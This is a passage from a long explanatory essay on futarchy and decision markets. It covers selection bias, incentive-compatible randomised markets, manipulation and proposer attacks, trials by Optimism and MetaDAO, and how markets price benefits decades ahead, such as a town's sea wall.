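A harsher criticism calls futarchy a parasite on whatever it governs, because the market could create the bias without any news from outside. Suppose someone proposes a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. National welfare will be 90 in good times and 40 in bad times, which are equally likely, and the bull lowers it by 2 either way. Traders come to believe that a market would approve such a luxury in 80% of good times and 20% of bad ones. Expected welfare is then

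0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 78

if the market approves the bull, and 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 40, or 50, if it doesn't. The bull wins, although everyone knows it does harm.

According to this argument, traders who priced only the bull's own effect would lose money, because bets conditional on approval mostly stand when the economy is good. The belief that approval goes with good times would sustain itself, since it raises the price that leads to approval. It would also benefit people with private news about the economy, who could put all their money in the market whose bets were more likely to stand instead of splitting it between two. The same process could lead to the rejection of a useful rescue package or the sea wall, because adopting either one suggests that trouble is coming.

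The mathematical version of the argument assumes the 80% and the 20% without showing how trading would produce them. Suppose trading is about to close with prices of 78 for approval and 50 for rejection, and nobody has any news about the economy. Everyone can see that the market will approve the bull, so approval is no longer a sign of good times. A contract on approval is then worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 40 − 2, or 63, and traders will sell until its price falls to that level. A contract on rejection would be worth 65 if the bull were rejected. A trader who buys rejection contracts until their price rises from 50 to just over 63 causes the rejection and holds contracts worth more than they cost. If the attempt fails, the exchange refunds the money. Because the trader risks so little, somebody should try this, and the market should reject the bull.

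The argument is more convincing if private news is scattered among traders. Suppose the news as a whole makes good times 80% likely if the bill is rejected. The contract on approval is correctly priced at 78, and the contract on rejection should be worth 80 but is stuck at 50. A trader who buys the rejection contract can profit only if its price passes 78, because otherwise the bill is approved and the purchase is refunded. Someone with a small budget who doesn't expect others to join in would only tie up money until the refund. A harmful bill could therefore get through in a thin or hurried market. The criticism goes too far in alleging that the method always fails, but the price of the option about to lose can be badly wrong.

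### Why choosing the highest price rewards lying

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the decision-maker in a market always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule can give every expert a reason to report what they believe. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy.

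Market prices imply that solar has a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If she corrects the solar price and does nothing else, the company chooses wind and refunds all bets on solar, so she earns nothing for saving it from a mistake.

She does better if she also pushes the price for wind below one-third. The company then chooses solar, which she thinks is the worse investment. It refunds her false bet on wind and pays her for correcting the solar price. With Hanson's market maker and *b* at $1,000, her expected profit is $231.

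A harbour expert could face the same temptation. If she knows the wall will work less well than traders believe, she can profit from that knowledge only if the town builds it. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) reports simulations in which software agents could manipulate and exploit a market in which a fixed rule determined the choice.

### Giving every option some chance

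The solution that Chen, Kash and colleagues propose in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* is to choose by lottery. The odds can strongly favour the option that looks best, but no option can have a zero chance. Payments on the chosen option are then multiplied by the inverse of its chance. If an option had a 5% chance, winnings and losses on it are 20 times as large. For an option with chance *d*, the two changes cancel out:

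*d* × (1/*d*) × expected payment = expected payment.

Traders expect the same profit from each option as they would from an ordinary prediction market on that option alone, so they gain nothing by influencing the choice.

Suppose the company chooses by lottery and gives the leading option a 95% chance. The trader corrects the solar price, wind takes the lead, and solar keeps a 5% chance. If the lottery picks solar, she is paid 20 times the usual amount, so her expected profit is $231 again. Lying about wind no longer helps her. If she pushes its price from 40% to 10%, she still expects to make $231 on solar, but she expects to lose $311 on wind.

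Chen and colleagues also proved that a payment rule can make traders prefer to report their true beliefs only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If two traders disagree only about an option that the company will never choose, no outcome can show which of them is right, so both expect the same payment from any given report. No payment rule can then make each of them prefer to report their own belief.

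The inverse scaling can correct decision selection bias as well. Suppose the 80% and 20% in the sea-wall example are the odds of a real lottery, which the council sets after reading the survey and then publishes, and suppose the survey reveals exactly how severe the seas will be. A with-wall contract gives no refund, but if the council builds, it pays the loss divided by the chance that was used. Its expected payment is

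0.5 × 0.8 × (60/0.8) + 0.5 × 0.2 × (20/0.2) = 40,

and the same calculation for the other contract gives 70. These are the true averages, and they show that the wall saves 30.

The guarantee of honesty applies only to each report taken by itself, so a trader who plans to trade again may still mislead others and profit later from their mistakes. It also requires that traders be indifferent to risk and to which option is chosen.

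### What randomising costs

The most serious drawback is that the lottery may make the wrong choice. If the wall saves $30 million on average, a 5% chance of not building it costs the town an expected $1.5 million, enough for 300 ground surveys. Chen and colleagues also doubt that anyone would keep a promise to follow the lottery. A manager who has just learned which of two developers works faster will want to hire that one, even if the lottery picks the other. If traders expect the manager to ignore the lottery, they have no reason to be honest about the slower developer.

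Unlikely options also require a large reserve. With *b* at $1,000 and an opening price of 50%, an ordinary market can cost its sponsor at most $693. That maximum rises to $13,863 for an option with a 5% chance of being chosen, and to $69,315 for one with a 1% chance. The expected cost stays the same, but the worst-case cost grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from the budget. A sponsor with $10,000 could afford to give an option as little as a 7% chance, and would give the favourite the rest.

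Traders face larger risks too. In an ordinary market, the geologist risks $223 by moving a price from 50% to 60%. With 20-fold scaling, she could owe $4,463. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) proposes contracts that avoid such debts. The trader pays in advance and gets no refund, and a winning contract pays $1 divided by the chance that its option is chosen. The geologist can then lose only $223. But if her 60% estimate is right, she has a 3% chance of collecting $8,109 and a 97% chance of losing her $223. Her expected profit is still $20, but few people would take that bet unless they enjoy gambling at long odds.

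The sponsor also takes on more risk in this design, because no one can predict how many contracts traders will buy on the option the lottery picks. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on part of the risk.

Overcoming Bias describes two cheaper ways to randomise. In one, the decision-maker rolls two dice. A coin toss decides the policy only if both show a one, and traders look at the prices for that case. The town would then have a 1-in-72 chance of wrongly leaving the wall unbuilt, at an expected cost of about $420,000. In the other, a futarchy would randomly reject 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. Hanson reasons that failing to make a good change usually does much less harm than making a bad one at random.

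The 5% rule would barely help the town if the no-wall market included every rejection, because most rejections would still follow a reassuring survey. The no-wall price would rise only from 52 to about 54, far below the true average of 70. A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random rejections, and in this example they would. The random rejections all follow an alarming survey, so the no-wall price would be 88, compared with 52 if the council builds. If the council were almost certain to build, most rejections would be random, and the simpler rule of counting every rejection would work better.

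A decision-maker who only wants the best option can avoid lotteries by asking one expert for a recommendation. Chen and colleagues showed that payments can make an honest recommendation the expert's best choice, for instance when the decision-maker wants the highest expected value. The town could promise the geologist $100 for every million by which its loss falls below 100 million. She would expect $6,000 if it built the wall and $3,000 if it didn't, so she would recommend the wall. But the town would have to choose the right expert, and it wouldn't learn what the harbour master and the insurer know.

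### Buying influence with refunded bets

Refunds can make it cheaper to manipulate a decision than a plain forecast. The developer with fields behind the harbour road wants the wall, so he pushes the estimated chance of a flood without one from 30% to 50%. In an ordinary market, he would pay $336 up front and lose $82 on average. In a decision market, if the push persuades the council to build, the exchange cancels all bets in the no-wall market and returns his $336, so he loses money only if the council doesn't build. Pushing down the estimated chance of a flood with the wall would be riskier for him, because those bets stand if the council builds.

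Randomising can make this worse if the market settles bets only when the choice is random, as with Hanson's dice. Suppose the council tosses a coin in 1% of cases. In the other 99%, it refunds all bets but still follows the prices 80% of the time. The developer's bets stand only if the coin rules out the wall, which happens 0.5% of the time, so his expected loss falls from $82 to 41 cents. If the council wouldn't otherwise have built, his expected gain from the wall is 0.99 × 0.8 × $100,000, or $79,200. He could stake up to $15.8 million and still come out ahead on average, even if he lost all of it whenever the bets stood.

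An honest trader has little reason to oppose him. Bringing the price back to 30% takes $511, for an expected gain of 41 cents. The trader would usually get the money back after the council's vote instead of in the 2050s, but even a few months' interest on $511 is more than 41 cents.

Some supporters of randomised markets suggest using lottery tickets as collateral. A ticket that pays $1 only if the bets stand should cost about half a cent, because the bets have a 0.5% chance of standing. The honest trader could therefore cover a $511 bet with $2.56 worth of tickets. The expected gain of 41 cents is a 16% return on $2.56, the same rate as a gain of $82 on $511. All debts would be paid as long as the seller could pay out on winning tickets. A seller who covered many markets with separate lotteries would need much less in reserve than the tickets' total face value.

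Lottery collateral solves the problem of tied-up money, but a reward of 41 cents is too small to get anyone to study the quay. The town would have to scale the payments 200-fold, as Chen and colleagues' rule requires, to bring the reward back to $82, and it would need a correspondingly large reserve. The developer's expected loss would also be $82, but that would hardly deter him when he stands to gain $79,200, and he could use the tickets himself.

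The rules for honest reporting don't solve this problem, because they assume that traders care only about their winnings. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) studied what happens when an expert has a stake in the decision. In his example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park or, if rain is likely, in a banquet hall, and the weather forecaster is related to the owner of the hall. The mayor can make honesty worthwhile by paying the forecaster enough to offset the loss from an unwelcome decision, but has to know how large that loss would be. Under the same approach, the town would have to pay the developer around $100,000 for not getting the wall, and every other landowner would soon claim a similar interest.

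Hanson warned of the same danger in *Conditional Markets*, that the gains from a decision might outweigh the losses from trading. He would rather let traders see how much each interested group has bought or sold than ban the group. If the town published the net purchases of people who own land behind the road, other traders could discount them, unless the developer traded through someone else.

Whoever writes the proposals may also be able to exploit the market. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* considers organisations that adopt a proposal if their asset trades at a higher price on condition that it passes than on condition that it fails. It describes several ways a proposer could raise the "pass" price above the "fail" price without creating matching value for the asset's owners, and concludes that such a system still needs people to review proposals. In the town, a committee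 would decide which harbour plans go to the market.

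## What happened when organisations let markets choose

A few organisations have used market prices to make real decisions, and the best-documented cases are blockchain projects. Many of these are DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), whose members govern a shared treasury, usually by voting in proportion to their holdings of a token that anyone can buy and sell. A DAO can replace the vote with a market more easily than a town could, because a program already controls its money and can act on the prices when trading ends.

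### Optimism's grants contest

Optimism runs a blockchain network and provides the software for a group of related networks, the Superchain. In spring 2025 it had a market and a committee, the Grants Council, each pick five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 OP apiece, in Optimism's own token. The grants were meant to increase each project's total value locked, the dollar value of its users' deposits. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* compares how much the two sets of picks grew over the 84 days from 20 March to 12 June.

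The forecasters traded with play money. Newcomers started with 50 tokens and existing contributors with more, and Optimism promised real OP to the most successful. For each project, forecasters could buy UP tokens if they thought the current estimate of its growth was too low, or DOWN tokens if too high. After removing 4,122 suspected bots, Optimism counted 430 forecasters, who made 5,898 trades.

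The market and the council both picked Rocket Pool and SuperForm. The market's five picks gained about $32.5 million more than the council's. Most of the difference came from one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind fifth place. The market's picks included the two best performers and also the worst project either side chose. The two top-ten lists had seven names in common, whereas two lists drawn at random from 22 projects would share four or five.

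The forecasts were far too high. They totalled about $239 million for the market's five picks, while a Grants Council member who replied to the findings put the actual gain at about $31 million. Even the projects had expected less than the forecasters did. Optimism suggests that people exaggerated because they had nothing to lose with play money, and because some wanted to win grants for particular projects. The market's opening settings may also have anchored the estimates.

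The market ranked Rocket Pool first, forecasting growth of $59 million, about a quarter of the total forecast, but its counted deposits stayed at zero. Rocket Pool apparently tried to get people to deposit its token anywhere on the Superchain, but the rules counted only deposits with Rocket Pool itself.

The council member also objected that the council made "a poor control group". The council normally studies detailed plans, but this time it had little more than a list of names, and the member left some voting slots blank. The member suggested comparing the market with a random selection instead. The Optimism Foundation replied that it had advised the council to handle the applications as usual, because the council's fuller information was part of what it wanted to test. Either way, the market was compared with a council that wasn't working in its normal way.

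The grants may also have had little to do with the growth. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* compares projects just above and below the market's cut-off, where fifth and sixth place had almost identical forecasts. Funded projects seemed to grow faster, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for each project's earlier trend. Its 8,514 daily observations came from only 22 projects. Five of the 17 projects it treated as unfunded, including sixth-placed Silo, were due grants of the same size from the council, which could have hidden part of any effect.

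A more basic problem was that forecasters estimated how much each project would grow if it received a grant, but nobody estimated its growth without one. Suppose one project would grow by $50 million with a grant and $49 million without, and another by $20 million with a grant and $5 million without. The contest would fund the first, although a grant would add 15 times as much growth to the second. The town would make the same mistake if it asked traders to forecast floods with a wall but not without one.

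### Choosing by the price of a token

MetaDAO launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023 and has Hanson as a paid adviser. It compares two market prices, which estimate what an organisation's own token would be worth if a proposal passes and if it fails.

A trader who deposits a token with MetaDAO receives a pass-token and a fail-token, and one who deposits a digital dollar receives a pass-dollar and a fail-dollar. Pass-tokens trade for pass-dollars, and fail-tokens for fail-dollars. If the proposal passes, the pass versions turn back into real tokens and dollars and the fail versions become worthless. If it fails, the reverse happens. Trades in the losing market therefore have no effect, as with refunded bets. A program then compares the average prices over the trading period. In the example in Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana*, a proposal passes if

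average pass price ≥ 1.03 × average fail price.

Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* (2025) counts 62 decisions in nine DAOs up to early 2025. The 42 or so made since May 2024 had drawn $2.26 million of trading, or about $54,000 each. The number of proposals has since passed 96. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* puts trading on proposals at $3.6 million for that quarter, up from $205,000 in the previous one. But MetaDAO's revenue from token-trading fees fell by almost 80% in the first quarter of 2026, to $556,000, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*.

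One contested decision was MetaDAO's own proposal, in October 2025, to sell $6 million of new tokens to two venture capital firms, DBA and Variant, so that its small team could keep going for longer and perhaps hire. The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* gives the price as about $4.08 a token, 30% to 40% below the market price. The proposal failed on 13 October after more than $878,000 of trading. The token rose 16% that day, though a popular launch on the platform also helped.

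Dilution explains much of the opposition. If 20 million tokens trade at $6, selling another 1.47 million for a total of $6 million leaves $126 million of value spread over 21.47 million tokens, or $5.87 each. Holders lose about 2% unless the team turns the money into something worth more than $6 million.

Later that month, traders approved a different sale, which raised $10 million. Blockworks' *Token Transparency MetaDAO*, a disclosure written by MetaDAO, lists about 1.3 million tokens sold privately in this period, which works out at roughly $7.70 each. Variant bought $2.5 million worth. Rejecting the earlier sale had therefore benefited holders within weeks. Timing also helped, since by July 2026 the token was 56% below its October high.

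### What changes when the token is the goal

A rule based on the token price seems to remove two of the worst problems with a thirty-year contract. No one has to judge the outcome, because the winning contract becomes an ordinary token, and money is tied up for only a few days, even if the decision's effects will last for decades. If buyers of the token look far ahead, its price today includes their estimate of distant profits.

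But there is also no set date when anyone checks the estimate, so a holder who is right about 2055 profits only if later buyers come to agree, as in the chain of yearly markets. MetaDAO's rule relies on the token market to value the distant future well, and none of MetaDAO's decisions has tested whether it does.

The rule also settles the goal in advance. Hanson wanted voters to choose a measure of welfare, but on MetaDAO, as Alea Research describes it, the result depends only on which outcome traders expect to give the higher token price. The welfare of people who don't own the token counts only if it affects that price. The town has no token, but the total value of its land would be a rough equivalent. If a wall prevents $100 million of damage in 2055, that should add about $32 million to land values today at 4% interest, provided buyers think that far ahead. Tenants' ruined furniture would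 hardly count. The developer's $100,000 gain on the fields behind the road, which gave him a reason to manipulate the flood market, would now be part of the total the town was trying to maximise.

Small decisions don't suit the rule either. Changing a DAO's mascot, an example from Blockworks, wouldn't move the token price. The threshold also excludes many useful proposals. MetaDAO's tokens were worth about $108 million in July 2026, so with a 3% threshold a proposal would have to add more than $3 million to that value to pass.

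The prices of thinly traded tokens are a poor guide even to large decisions. *Futarchy in decentralized science*, a 2025 study of DAOs that fund research, favours explicit goals, such as money raised or milestones reached, over token prices, because these DAOs' tokens trade thinly and their prices follow sentiment in the crypto market. General news should move the pass and fail prices together, so its effect should largely cancel out, but the gaps left by thin trading won't. The study also found that its own version of the rule would have agreed with every past decision it examined at VitaDAO. This is weak evidence about markets, because nobody traded and the researchers assigned the values themselves, already knowing how the votes had gone.

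### Attacks and gatekeepers

If anyone can submit a proposal, someone may design one to exploit the rule. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* works through five ways to do this, using a 2% threshold and a token worth $1 if the proposal fails.

The crudest manipulation is to request money and then buy enough tokens to make the proposal pass. Suppose a proposer requests $1 million for consulting that the organisation doesn't need. If the proposal passes, the token will be worth 98 cents, so the proposer has to hold the pass price at $1.02 and overpays by 4 cents for every token that others sell. If they sell 10 million, this costs the proposer $400,000 and leaves a profit of $600,000. The proposer would break even only if they sold 25 million. Many holders won't sell, because they would rather own a token that has lost a little value than hold cash.

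Another proposer promises useful work for $300,000 but treats the work, which would cost $180,000, as optional. If the proposer skips the work, they lose 3 cents on each token they bought to keep the pass price up. If others sell them 4 million tokens, the loss is $120,000, so skipping the work is cheaper. If others sell them 10 million, the loss would be $300,000, so the proposer does the work.

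Keeping a proposal vague can deter sceptics from betting against it. Suppose a sceptic thinks a confidential deal is 60% likely to be bad. Betting against it would gain $26,000 if the deal is bad and lose $60,000 if it is good. The expected loss is $8,400, so the sceptic does not bet, despite thinking the deal is probably bad. A proposer can also exploit decision selection bias by submitting a plan just before the news that will show whether it is good.

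The last attack works without manipulating prices. A firm that supplies liquidity demands $500,000 for services worth $100,000 and threatens to leave if the organisation refuses. The bad deal lowers the pass price to 99 cents, but the threat lowers the fail price to 96.5 cents, so the proposal passes. In the town, the contractor who maintains the floodgates could threaten to stop unless the council bought its overpriced wall. Traders would be right that refusing was worse, so a council that followed their prices would give in to the threat.

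A reader replied that the danger is more theoretical than practical. If an organisation approves one extractive proposal, traders should expect more, so they would discount the pass-token by much more than the sum at stake. The reader would have discounted one DAO's token by 5% to 10% over a job request that might have cost the DAO 1% or 2%. The attack's proponent answered that the same threshold applies to every proposal, so passing one doesn't make the next more likely to pass.

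MetaDAO reports that a trader named Ben Hawkins put about $250,000 into trying to pass a proposal to buy treasury tokens far below the market price, but other traders defeated it. MetaDAO concedes that anyone with enough capital can still pass or block any proposal, though an unpopular one costs more to pass.

The proposed remedy is a group of gatekeepers who reject vague proposals, refuse threats and insist on enforceable promises. This gives the gatekeepers a power that the market was supposed to replace, since they could let their own bad proposals through and block everyone else's. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) makes the related point that a handful of people might decide how a futarchy frames a question, even if the members formally approve it.

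MetaDAO already has something close to a gatekeeper. Its disclosure describes no privileged roles in governance, but lists a small group of keyholders, including members of the company that builds the platform, who can remove or cancel proposals that can't otherwise go ahead. MetaDAO plans to abolish these powers eventually, which would leave it more exposed to the attacks.

People also have to carry out the market's decision. In June 2026 traders approved a buyout of holders of ZKFG, a token linked to a protocol called Zinc, but nobody executed it because the proposal contained invalid instructions and had no money in escrow. Zinc opposed a second version, and the two sides went into private talks (Solana Compass, *ZINC blocks MetaDAO buyout proposal as governance dispute heads to private talks*). A third version passed on 20 June after three days and $647,450 of trading (Solana Compass,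 *MetaDAO's futarchy just executed its first onchain take private*, 2026). Its backers held about 65% of the circulating tokens. The pass price closed at 16.1 cents, above the buyout offer of 15 cents. Traders may have hoped for better terms if the buyers failed to put up the money within the seven days allowed, or some may have been buying to get the deal through.

### From three months to thirty years

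Optimism waited 84 days, the longest wait for a planned measurement in any of these cases. The grants had less time than that to take effect because they arrived about two weeks after the selection.

A fast result doesn't always show whether the choice was right. In March 2026 holders of Ranger Finance's token accused its team of overstating revenue and proposed to liquidate the treasury. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance liquidation divides opinions on futarchic markets* reports that the proposal passed after three days of trading, and that $5.04 million was withdrawn from the treasury and trading pools to be returned to holders. The snapshot to determine their shares was due nine days after the proposal. Supporters thought the decision protected investors, while critics thought uninformed traders had forced a bad outcome. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance winds down* (2026) reports that Ranger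 later shut down, so nobody will find out what it would have done with the money. The town will have the same difficulty in 2055, because it will see the harbour either with a wall or without one, and can't compare the two.

Repeated trials can avoid this problem for small decisions. Over thirty years, the town could run about 130 trials of 84 days each, choosing some projects at random for comparison. It would learn whether traders pick harbour repairs better than a committee does and how often people game the proposals. But it could complete only one thirty-year forecast in that time.

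Optimism's forecasters also had an easier task than forecasters for a sea wall would. Optimism had five grants to give away, so it needed only to rank the projects, and a ranking can be correct even if every forecast is too high. The council has to compare the wall's benefits with its cost. If a wall costs $20 million and traders expect it to save $77 million, but their error is as large as Optimism's, the wall would actually save only $10 million.

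The failures in these trials are better evidence about long decisions than the successes. If forecasters can misread a question that runs for 84 days, they can misread one that runs until 2055, when fewer people will remember what it meant. Balancer & Beets' growth over one spring gives little reason to trust a price for flood damage in the 2050s. The town could still try the method on small harbour works that it can inspect within a year or two, with real money and a price for leaving each job undone. If traders couldn't tell which repairs were worth paying for, the council would have good reason not to rely on them for the wall.

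## Moving resources between distant dates

Suppose the council trusted its market, and the prices indicated that a $20 million wall would save the town far more than it costs. Somebody would still have to pay for it, and the cement and labour would have to come from today's economy, while most of the benefit would go to residents in the 2050s. Economists know in some detail what markets would need to arrange such an exchange, and the town has very little of it.

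### Trading everything in advance

In the 1950s Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu described an economy in which people meet once, trade promises to deliver goods at every future date and in every circumstance, and then keep those promises. The same object counts as a different good if it is delivered at a different date or in different circumstances. A pump delivered in 2055 if the sea has risen by 40 centimetres is a different good from a pump delivered that year if it hasn't. The flood contract is a promise of this kind, except that it delivers a dollar.

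Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, credits the two economists with settling two of the oldest and most important questions in economics. The first was whether any set of prices could balance supply and demand for every good at once. They proved that such prices exist under certain conditions. The second was whether the outcome would be wasteful. The outcome at those prices is Pareto efficient, meaning that no rearrangement of goods can help one person without hurting another.

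The conditions are demanding. Everyone with a stake must attend the meeting and keep their promises, and nobody can be big enough to move prices alone. Each good must also affect only the people who buy it. A flood wall doesn't meet that condition, because it keeps a cellar dry whether or not its owner paid for the wall. Even if all the residents of 2055 could attend, each might wait for the others to buy the wall.

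The meeting would also need more than a billion prices for pumps in 2055 alone, because with one yes-or-no event a year, thirty years can unfold in more than a billion ways. Arrow's shortcut was for people to trade only claims to money in advance and buy the pumps when the time comes. But they then have to know what pumps will cost in each case. In *Temporary General Equilibrium in a Sequential Trading Model* (1973), traders are unsure about later prices, which allows speculation.

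### Traders who haven't been born

People born in 2040 cannot offer anything for a wall in 2026. Someone could make a promise on their behalf, but it is worth little unless a court or government survives into the 2050s and enforces it.

The nearest substitute is public debt. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026) gives the yield on the US government's longest bonds on 25 November. If the town could borrow $20 million at that rate, it would repay about $1.34 million a year for thirty years. Lenders would spend less today so that the town could buy cement, and taxpayers up to 2056 would repay them, including people who had no chance to refuse when the council took on the debt.

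The absence of future people isn't the only obstacle. In 1958 Paul Samuelson published a model with overlapping generations, in which people are always being born and dying, and trade may leave everyone worse off than they could be. Suppose each person lives for two periods and catches three fish when young and one when old. Fish can't be stored, and people prefer an even diet, so their satisfaction is the number they eat when young multiplied by the number they eat when old. Without trade, everyone scores 3 × 1 = 3. If every young person gave one fish to an old person, everyone would eat two fish in each period and score 4. The people who are already old at the start would also gain a fish. But no two people can make this deal, because the old person will be dead when it is time to repay.

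In a 1971 paper, Karl Shell considered what would happen if everybody who will ever live could meet before the first day and trade, as in Arrow and Debreu's economy. Spear and Wright (2001), in *An Interview with Karl Shell*, count the paper among the classics of the field. In the fish example, everyone still scores 3 after such a meeting, even though all the markets exist and nobody breaks a promise. Supply and demand balance only if each fish costs three times as much as a fish one period earlier, and at those prices everybody prefers to keep their own catch.

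The usual proof of efficiency fails because the future has no end. The proof adds up the value of all goods at market prices and shows that any better arrangement would cost more than everybody's combined wealth. Here the successive values are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so the total is infinite and the comparison can't be made. *Existence and Calculation of Optimal Equilibria on Overlapping Generations Economies* (2025) attributes the difference from classical theory to the "double infinity" of households and dated goods.

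Whether real economies are in this position depends on whether all future output has a finite value today. *The Risk-free Rate and the Risk-adjusted Growth Rate* (Panageas, 2026) uses an episode in which the French government issued bonds linked to economic growth. The risk-adjusted growth rate was higher than the risk-free interest rate, which implies that the value isn't finite. This is only one episode, but it suggests that real economies can have the same problem as the fish example.

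However, the model is not an argument for the sea wall, because the extra fish go from the young to the old and nobody sends anything to distant descendants. If the world has a last generation, its young people give up a fish and never get one back.

### Selling to the next owner

People in the fish economy could solve their problem with money. A young person trades a fish for a token and, when old, trades the token for a fish from the next generation. The token is useless in itself, and people accept it only because they expect to pass it on. Geanakoplos, in *Overlapping Generations Models of General Equilibrium*, lists valuable money among the features that set these models apart from Arrow and Debreu's.

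A chain of resales can also lead people to care about dates after their own deaths. Suppose that a wall would prevent $100,000 of damage to one house on the quay in 2056, that everyone knows this, and that buyers discount the future at 4% a year. The wall would then add this much to the price of the house:

| Year of sale | Added value |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $30,800 |
| 2036 | $45,600 |
| 2046 | $67,600 |
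| 2056, just before the flood | $100,000 |

An owner aged 80 who plans to sell this year has a reason to vote for the wall if her share of the cost is less than $30,800. This is true even if she has no children and doesn't care about 2056, as long as she can find a buyer who expects to find another buyer.

The chain breaks if a buyer in the middle doesn't know about the danger, or expects the government to compensate flooded owners. It also carries only benefits that someone owns and can sell, so it leaves out the harbour master's job.

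House buyers can also pass on mistakes, as in the chain of yearly markets. If this year's buyer overpays by $10,000, they lose nothing as long as the buyer in 2056 overpays by $32,400, which is the same sum with 4% interest. Unlike the flood contract, a house has no settlement date that would expose the error.

### How far ahead markets set prices

Most futures trading concerns the next few months or years. The main American contract for crude oil, one of the most heavily traded commodities, has delivery dates up to about ten years ahead, but few people trade the distant ones. Government bonds reach further, up to thirty years for those the US Treasury normally offers.

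Even thirty-year interest rates can change quickly. The yield on thirty-year US Treasury bonds was 4.632% at its lowest in February 2026 and 5.664% at its highest in October. Discounted at those rates, the value of $1 million due in thirty years fell from $257,000 to $192,000 in about seven months. The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) attributes part of the rise to worries about inflation and to heavy borrowing by companies. A town that compared the wall's cost with its distant benefits in February could have reached a different answer in October using the same information about the sea.

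A few borrowers have sold 100-year bonds, but such contracts can fail long before they mature. Argentina sold one in 2017 and defaulted in 2020.

Some of the best evidence on longer horizons comes from housing. In England and Wales, people can buy a flat as a freehold, which lasts forever, or as a leasehold, which gives them the flat for a fixed number of years before it goes back to the freeholder. Leases commonly start at 99 to 999 years, and owners can sell whatever time is left. The price difference between a freehold and a 100-year lease on the same flat is therefore what buyers pay for use of the flat more than 100 years from now.

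Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, estimated this difference from almost 1.4 million sales of flats between 2004 and 2013. They compared flats that sold in the same small area in the same month and adjusted for size, age, condition and other features:

| Years left on the lease | Price compared with a similar freehold |
|---|---|
| 80–99 | 16% lower |
| 100–124 | 10% lower |
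| 125–149 | 8% lower |
| 150–300 | 3% lower |
| 700 or more | About the same |

In Singapore, leases with 96 to 100 years left sold for 11.8% less than freeholds. In the simplest model, the size of the gap is

e^(−(*r* − *g*)*T*),

where *T* is the number of years left, *r* is the rate at which buyers discount future rent, and *g* is the growth rate of rents. A 12% gap at 100 years makes *r* − *g* about 2.1%. Rents grew about 0.5% a year after inflation, so *r* is about 2.6%. Giglio and his co-authors conclude that buyers discount payments more than a century away at less than 2.6% a year. With a conventional return on housing of 6.5% and rent growth of 2%, the gap would have been only 1%.

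Buyers might have had other reasons to pay less for short leases. Giglio and colleagues checked about 29,000 London rental listings and found that tenants paid the same rent whatever the length of the owner's lease, so the flats seem to have been equally good to live in. Very long leases sold for as much as freeholds, which means buyers didn't simply dislike leases.

*Rates of discount past* (Silva and Szumilo, 2026) casts doubt on these checks. It repeated the English analysis with public records from the same years and found the same basic pattern, but the link between lease length and price disappeared when it adjusted for differences between buildings or for the original length of the lease. Buildings with short leases may just be worse. *The Time Value of Housing* (Bracke, 2017) used older sales, from before leaseholders gained the right to extend, and put *r* − *g* at around 3% at 100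 years, which implies a gap of 5%. The conclusion that some buyers pay something for the distant future is safer than the 2.6% figure.

The leases also depend on governments that can change the terms. During the study's period, English leaseholders could demand an extension, and a tribunal set the price if the two sides couldn't agree. In Singapore, the state owns much of the land, and between 2007 and 2010 officials approved about 60% of applications to extend leases.

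Small differences in the rate matter enormously over a century. This is what $1 million due in 100 years is worth today:

| Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 1% | $370,000 |
| 2% | $138,000 |
| 2.6% | $77,000 |
| 4% | $20,000 |
| 7% | $1,150 |

When Giglio and colleagues wrote their paper, the US Office of Management and Budget recommended discount rates from 1% to 7% for projects that affect later generations. A benefit 100 years away has a present value more than 300 times higher at 1% than at 7%.

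### Bets that nobody could collect

A resale chain needs a next buyer, and a large enough catastrophe would leave none. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a disaster kills everyone by 2055. If that happens, nobody will be alive to spend the dollar, so YES is worth nothing, while NO pays whenever anyone is alive to use the money. The price of YES should therefore be about zero whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 90%.

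The same problem can distort contracts on other events. In an example from *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1. If it doesn't pay, there is a one-in-three chance that the buyer breaks even, because a loss doesn't matter to anyone who has died. The buyer's break-even price *p* is then

*p* = 0.5 + 0.5 × ⅓ × *p*,

or 60 cents. Extinction works like the refund in a conditional market, so the price is too high for an event that is only 50% likely.

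As a fix, Hanson proposes trading something that stays valuable until just before the end. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a shelter in a mine with years of food and power, always occupied by a few dozen people. A ticket gives its holder a place there for a certain period. Traders who expect trouble in that period would pay more for a ticket, and if they were right, they would benefit while still alive.

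Ticket prices would also rise with general wealth or fall with higher interest rates. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore pairs each refuge with an equally basic hotel above ground and measures the price of a refuge ticket in hotel tickets. Suppose a hotel ticket costs $100, a place in the refuge would be worth $1 million to someone facing a disaster, and the chance of a disaster during the stay is 1 in 10,000. The refuge ticket is then worth $100 for the stay plus $100 for the protection, or two hotel tickets. If the chance of a disaster doubles, the refuge ticket is worth three hotel tickets.

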